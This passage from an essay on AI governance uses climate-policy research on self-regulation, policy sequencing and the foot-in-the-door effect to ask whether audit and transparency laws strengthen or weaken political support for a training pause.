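Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, obtained a different result in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They considered that company action might make people think the problem was being handled, or might alert them to a problem that needed a law. Their results suggest that when companies announce a change in practice, support for making it compulsory can increase, though the effect depends on a person's politics.

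The results may differ because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already announced, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programmes. If so, voluntary audits would make it easier to pass a law requiring audits and harder to pass one pausing training.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Companies can discourage a law even if they mislead nobody. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a paper by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett from 2000, explains how. In their model, citizens have to pay to take part in politics, for instance by gathering information and organising a campaign. Companies move first and can make voluntary improvements that leave citizens too little to gain from campaigning. Some simple numbers show the logic:

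- A law on pollution would bring citizens benefits worth $100 million and cost the industry $60 million. A successful campaign for it would cost citizens $30 million. They would gain $70 million overall, so they campaign.
- If the industry first makes voluntary cuts worth $70 million to citizens, the law would add only another $30 million. That no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign, so citizens stay out of politics.
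- Companies make the cheapest cuts first, so the voluntary ones cost them only $35 million. They save $25 million, and citizens end up with the same $70 million as before.

The example treats the law's strictness as fixed, whereas in the model the two sides compete to influence it. Either way, substitution can be harmless or even beneficial here, because society avoids spending resources on a political fight. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups was growing, and treated that growth as a sign that regulation was more likely. But local concern about pollution could have increased membership and also led companies to cut releases for other reasons, such as the threat of lawsuits.

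If a campaign in the example cost only $10 million, the industry would have to offer cuts worth $90 million to prevent one. A movement for a training pause could therefore win stricter company safeguards without ever winning a pause, as long as the threat of a law was credible. In this case, the push for a pause affects deployment-side rules, while Dickens examined the effect in the other direction.

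Now suppose citizens think voluntary measures are worth twice their real value. The industry can then prevent the campaign with cuts actually worth $35 million, and citizens lose half of what they would otherwise have gained. The nudge experiments make this mistake look likely, since participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax. Outsiders will find it even harder to judge the value of an AI company's safety framework, especially if they cannot see the tests behind it.

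Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add boycotts and a regulator who can step in over time. When a regulator is present, the company restrains itself to prevent public regulation, while activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A delay of a few years may be tolerable for many kinds of pollution, but it would matter much more if AI became dangerous as quickly as Amodei fears.

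### Modest policies that led to strict ones

Research on policy sequencing is the main challenge to the pessimistic view that small measures weaken support for large ones. It examines how governments tighten rules over years, which a five-minute survey cannot measure. Jonas Meckling and colleagues (2015) argued that governments should support clean industries before pricing carbon, because this support creates companies that gain from a carbon price. Michael Pahle and colleagues (2018) described how early policies can remove the barriers to stricter ones. Subsidies and targets make clean technology cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, new industries lobby against fossil-fuel companies, and officials build the institutions they need to enforce tighter limits.

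California is one of Pahle and colleagues' two cases. In 2002 the state required utilities to get 20% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. A 2006 law committed the state to cutting its total emissions to the 1990 level by 2020. In 2010 two oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, paid for much of a campaign to suspend that law by referendum. Clean-energy investors helped fund the opposition, and about 62% of voters rejected the suspension. California started charging large polluters for emissions in 2013, through a cap on the total and a market in permits. In 2018 it set a goal of 100% carbon-free electricity by 2045.

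Californians have long cared more than most Americans about the environment, and this concern could explain every step. The referendum is better evidence than the order of the laws because people with a financial interest in clean energy defended a strict law against an attempt to suspend it. But some of those investors were committed environmentalists who would probably have opposed the suspension anyway.

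The sequence also displaced some rules. When legislators extended the permit market in 2017, they barred local air-quality districts from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for the plants it covered. A policy can thus strengthen state regulation while blocking local limits, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict states in a similar way.

How well the theory fits AI depends on who would profit from the next step. Solar companies gain from a carbon price because it raises their competitors' costs. Mandatory AI audits would create an industry of auditors and verifiers, who would gain from more frequent and stricter audits. A long halt in training could leave them with fewer new models to examine, although a verified halt would also need inspectors. The theory therefore predicts a move from disclosure to audits, which Illinois has already made, more clearly than a move from audits to a pause.

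Audits could still make a later pause easier to carry out by training inspectors and testing ways to measure what companies do with their chips. Pahle and colleagues would count these as removing barriers. But companies can usually comply with a stricter climate policy more cheaply as technology improves. A developer under a training pause has no equivalent of solar power to switch to, so its opposition may not weaken in the same way.

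### Small requests and large ones

Dickens's hope that a vote for one AI law prepares politicians for a stronger one resembles the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign on the same subject.

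Later experiments rarely found such a large difference. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite effect. The review gives some support for reinforcement, but not enough to predict what will follow any particular first step.

One explanation for these mixed results is that a small act can make people feel either committed to a cause or that they have done enough. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises presenting green behaviour as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Supporters of SB 53 described it as a first step. This advice would be harder to apply to the accord, whose signatories include a president who opposes a slowdown.

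Legislators also differ from the householders in foot-in-the-door experiments, who usually aren't offered deals. A legislator may vote for an AI audit law in return for a promise that Congress will go no further, much as American military leaders accepted the partial test ban in return for more underground testing.

### From survey answers to votes on AI

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether transparency or audit rules change support for a training pause. Surveys on AI, including the one Bullock and colleagues analysed, show which people favour restrictions, but not what the same people would want if different rules were already in force.

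A simple, affordable survey could test this directly. Researchers could tell one group about an audit law, tell another about the same law and add that it leaves companies free to train larger models, and tell a third nothing. If 40% of the third group supported a pause, each group would need about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. A similar test on Congress is not feasible, because even with all 535 members split into two equal groups, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 percentage points or more.

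The climate results are therefore a reason to take the reassurance effect seriously, but they are a poor basis for estimating its size in AI politics. Participants made hypothetical choices, usually moments after reading about the mild measure, and faced no lobbying or new incidents that could have changed their minds. The research on officials and policy-school graduates makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake only uninformed voters make, but those participants did not have to answer to a party or win an election.

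Even a real loss of support changes the outcome of a vote only when the vote is close. If an audit law led a fifth of a pause's supporters in a 100-member chamber to withdraw, a bill with 60 supporters would drop to 48 and fail. A bill with 75 would keep 60 and pass, and one with 20 would have failed anyway. In 2026 a pause had far too little support to pass Congress, so audit rules were unlikely to deprive it of a majority soon. They could matter much more after a serious incident had brought a pause close to passing. But by then the same rules might have produced the evidence and the inspectors that a pause would need, an effect that none of these experiments measured.
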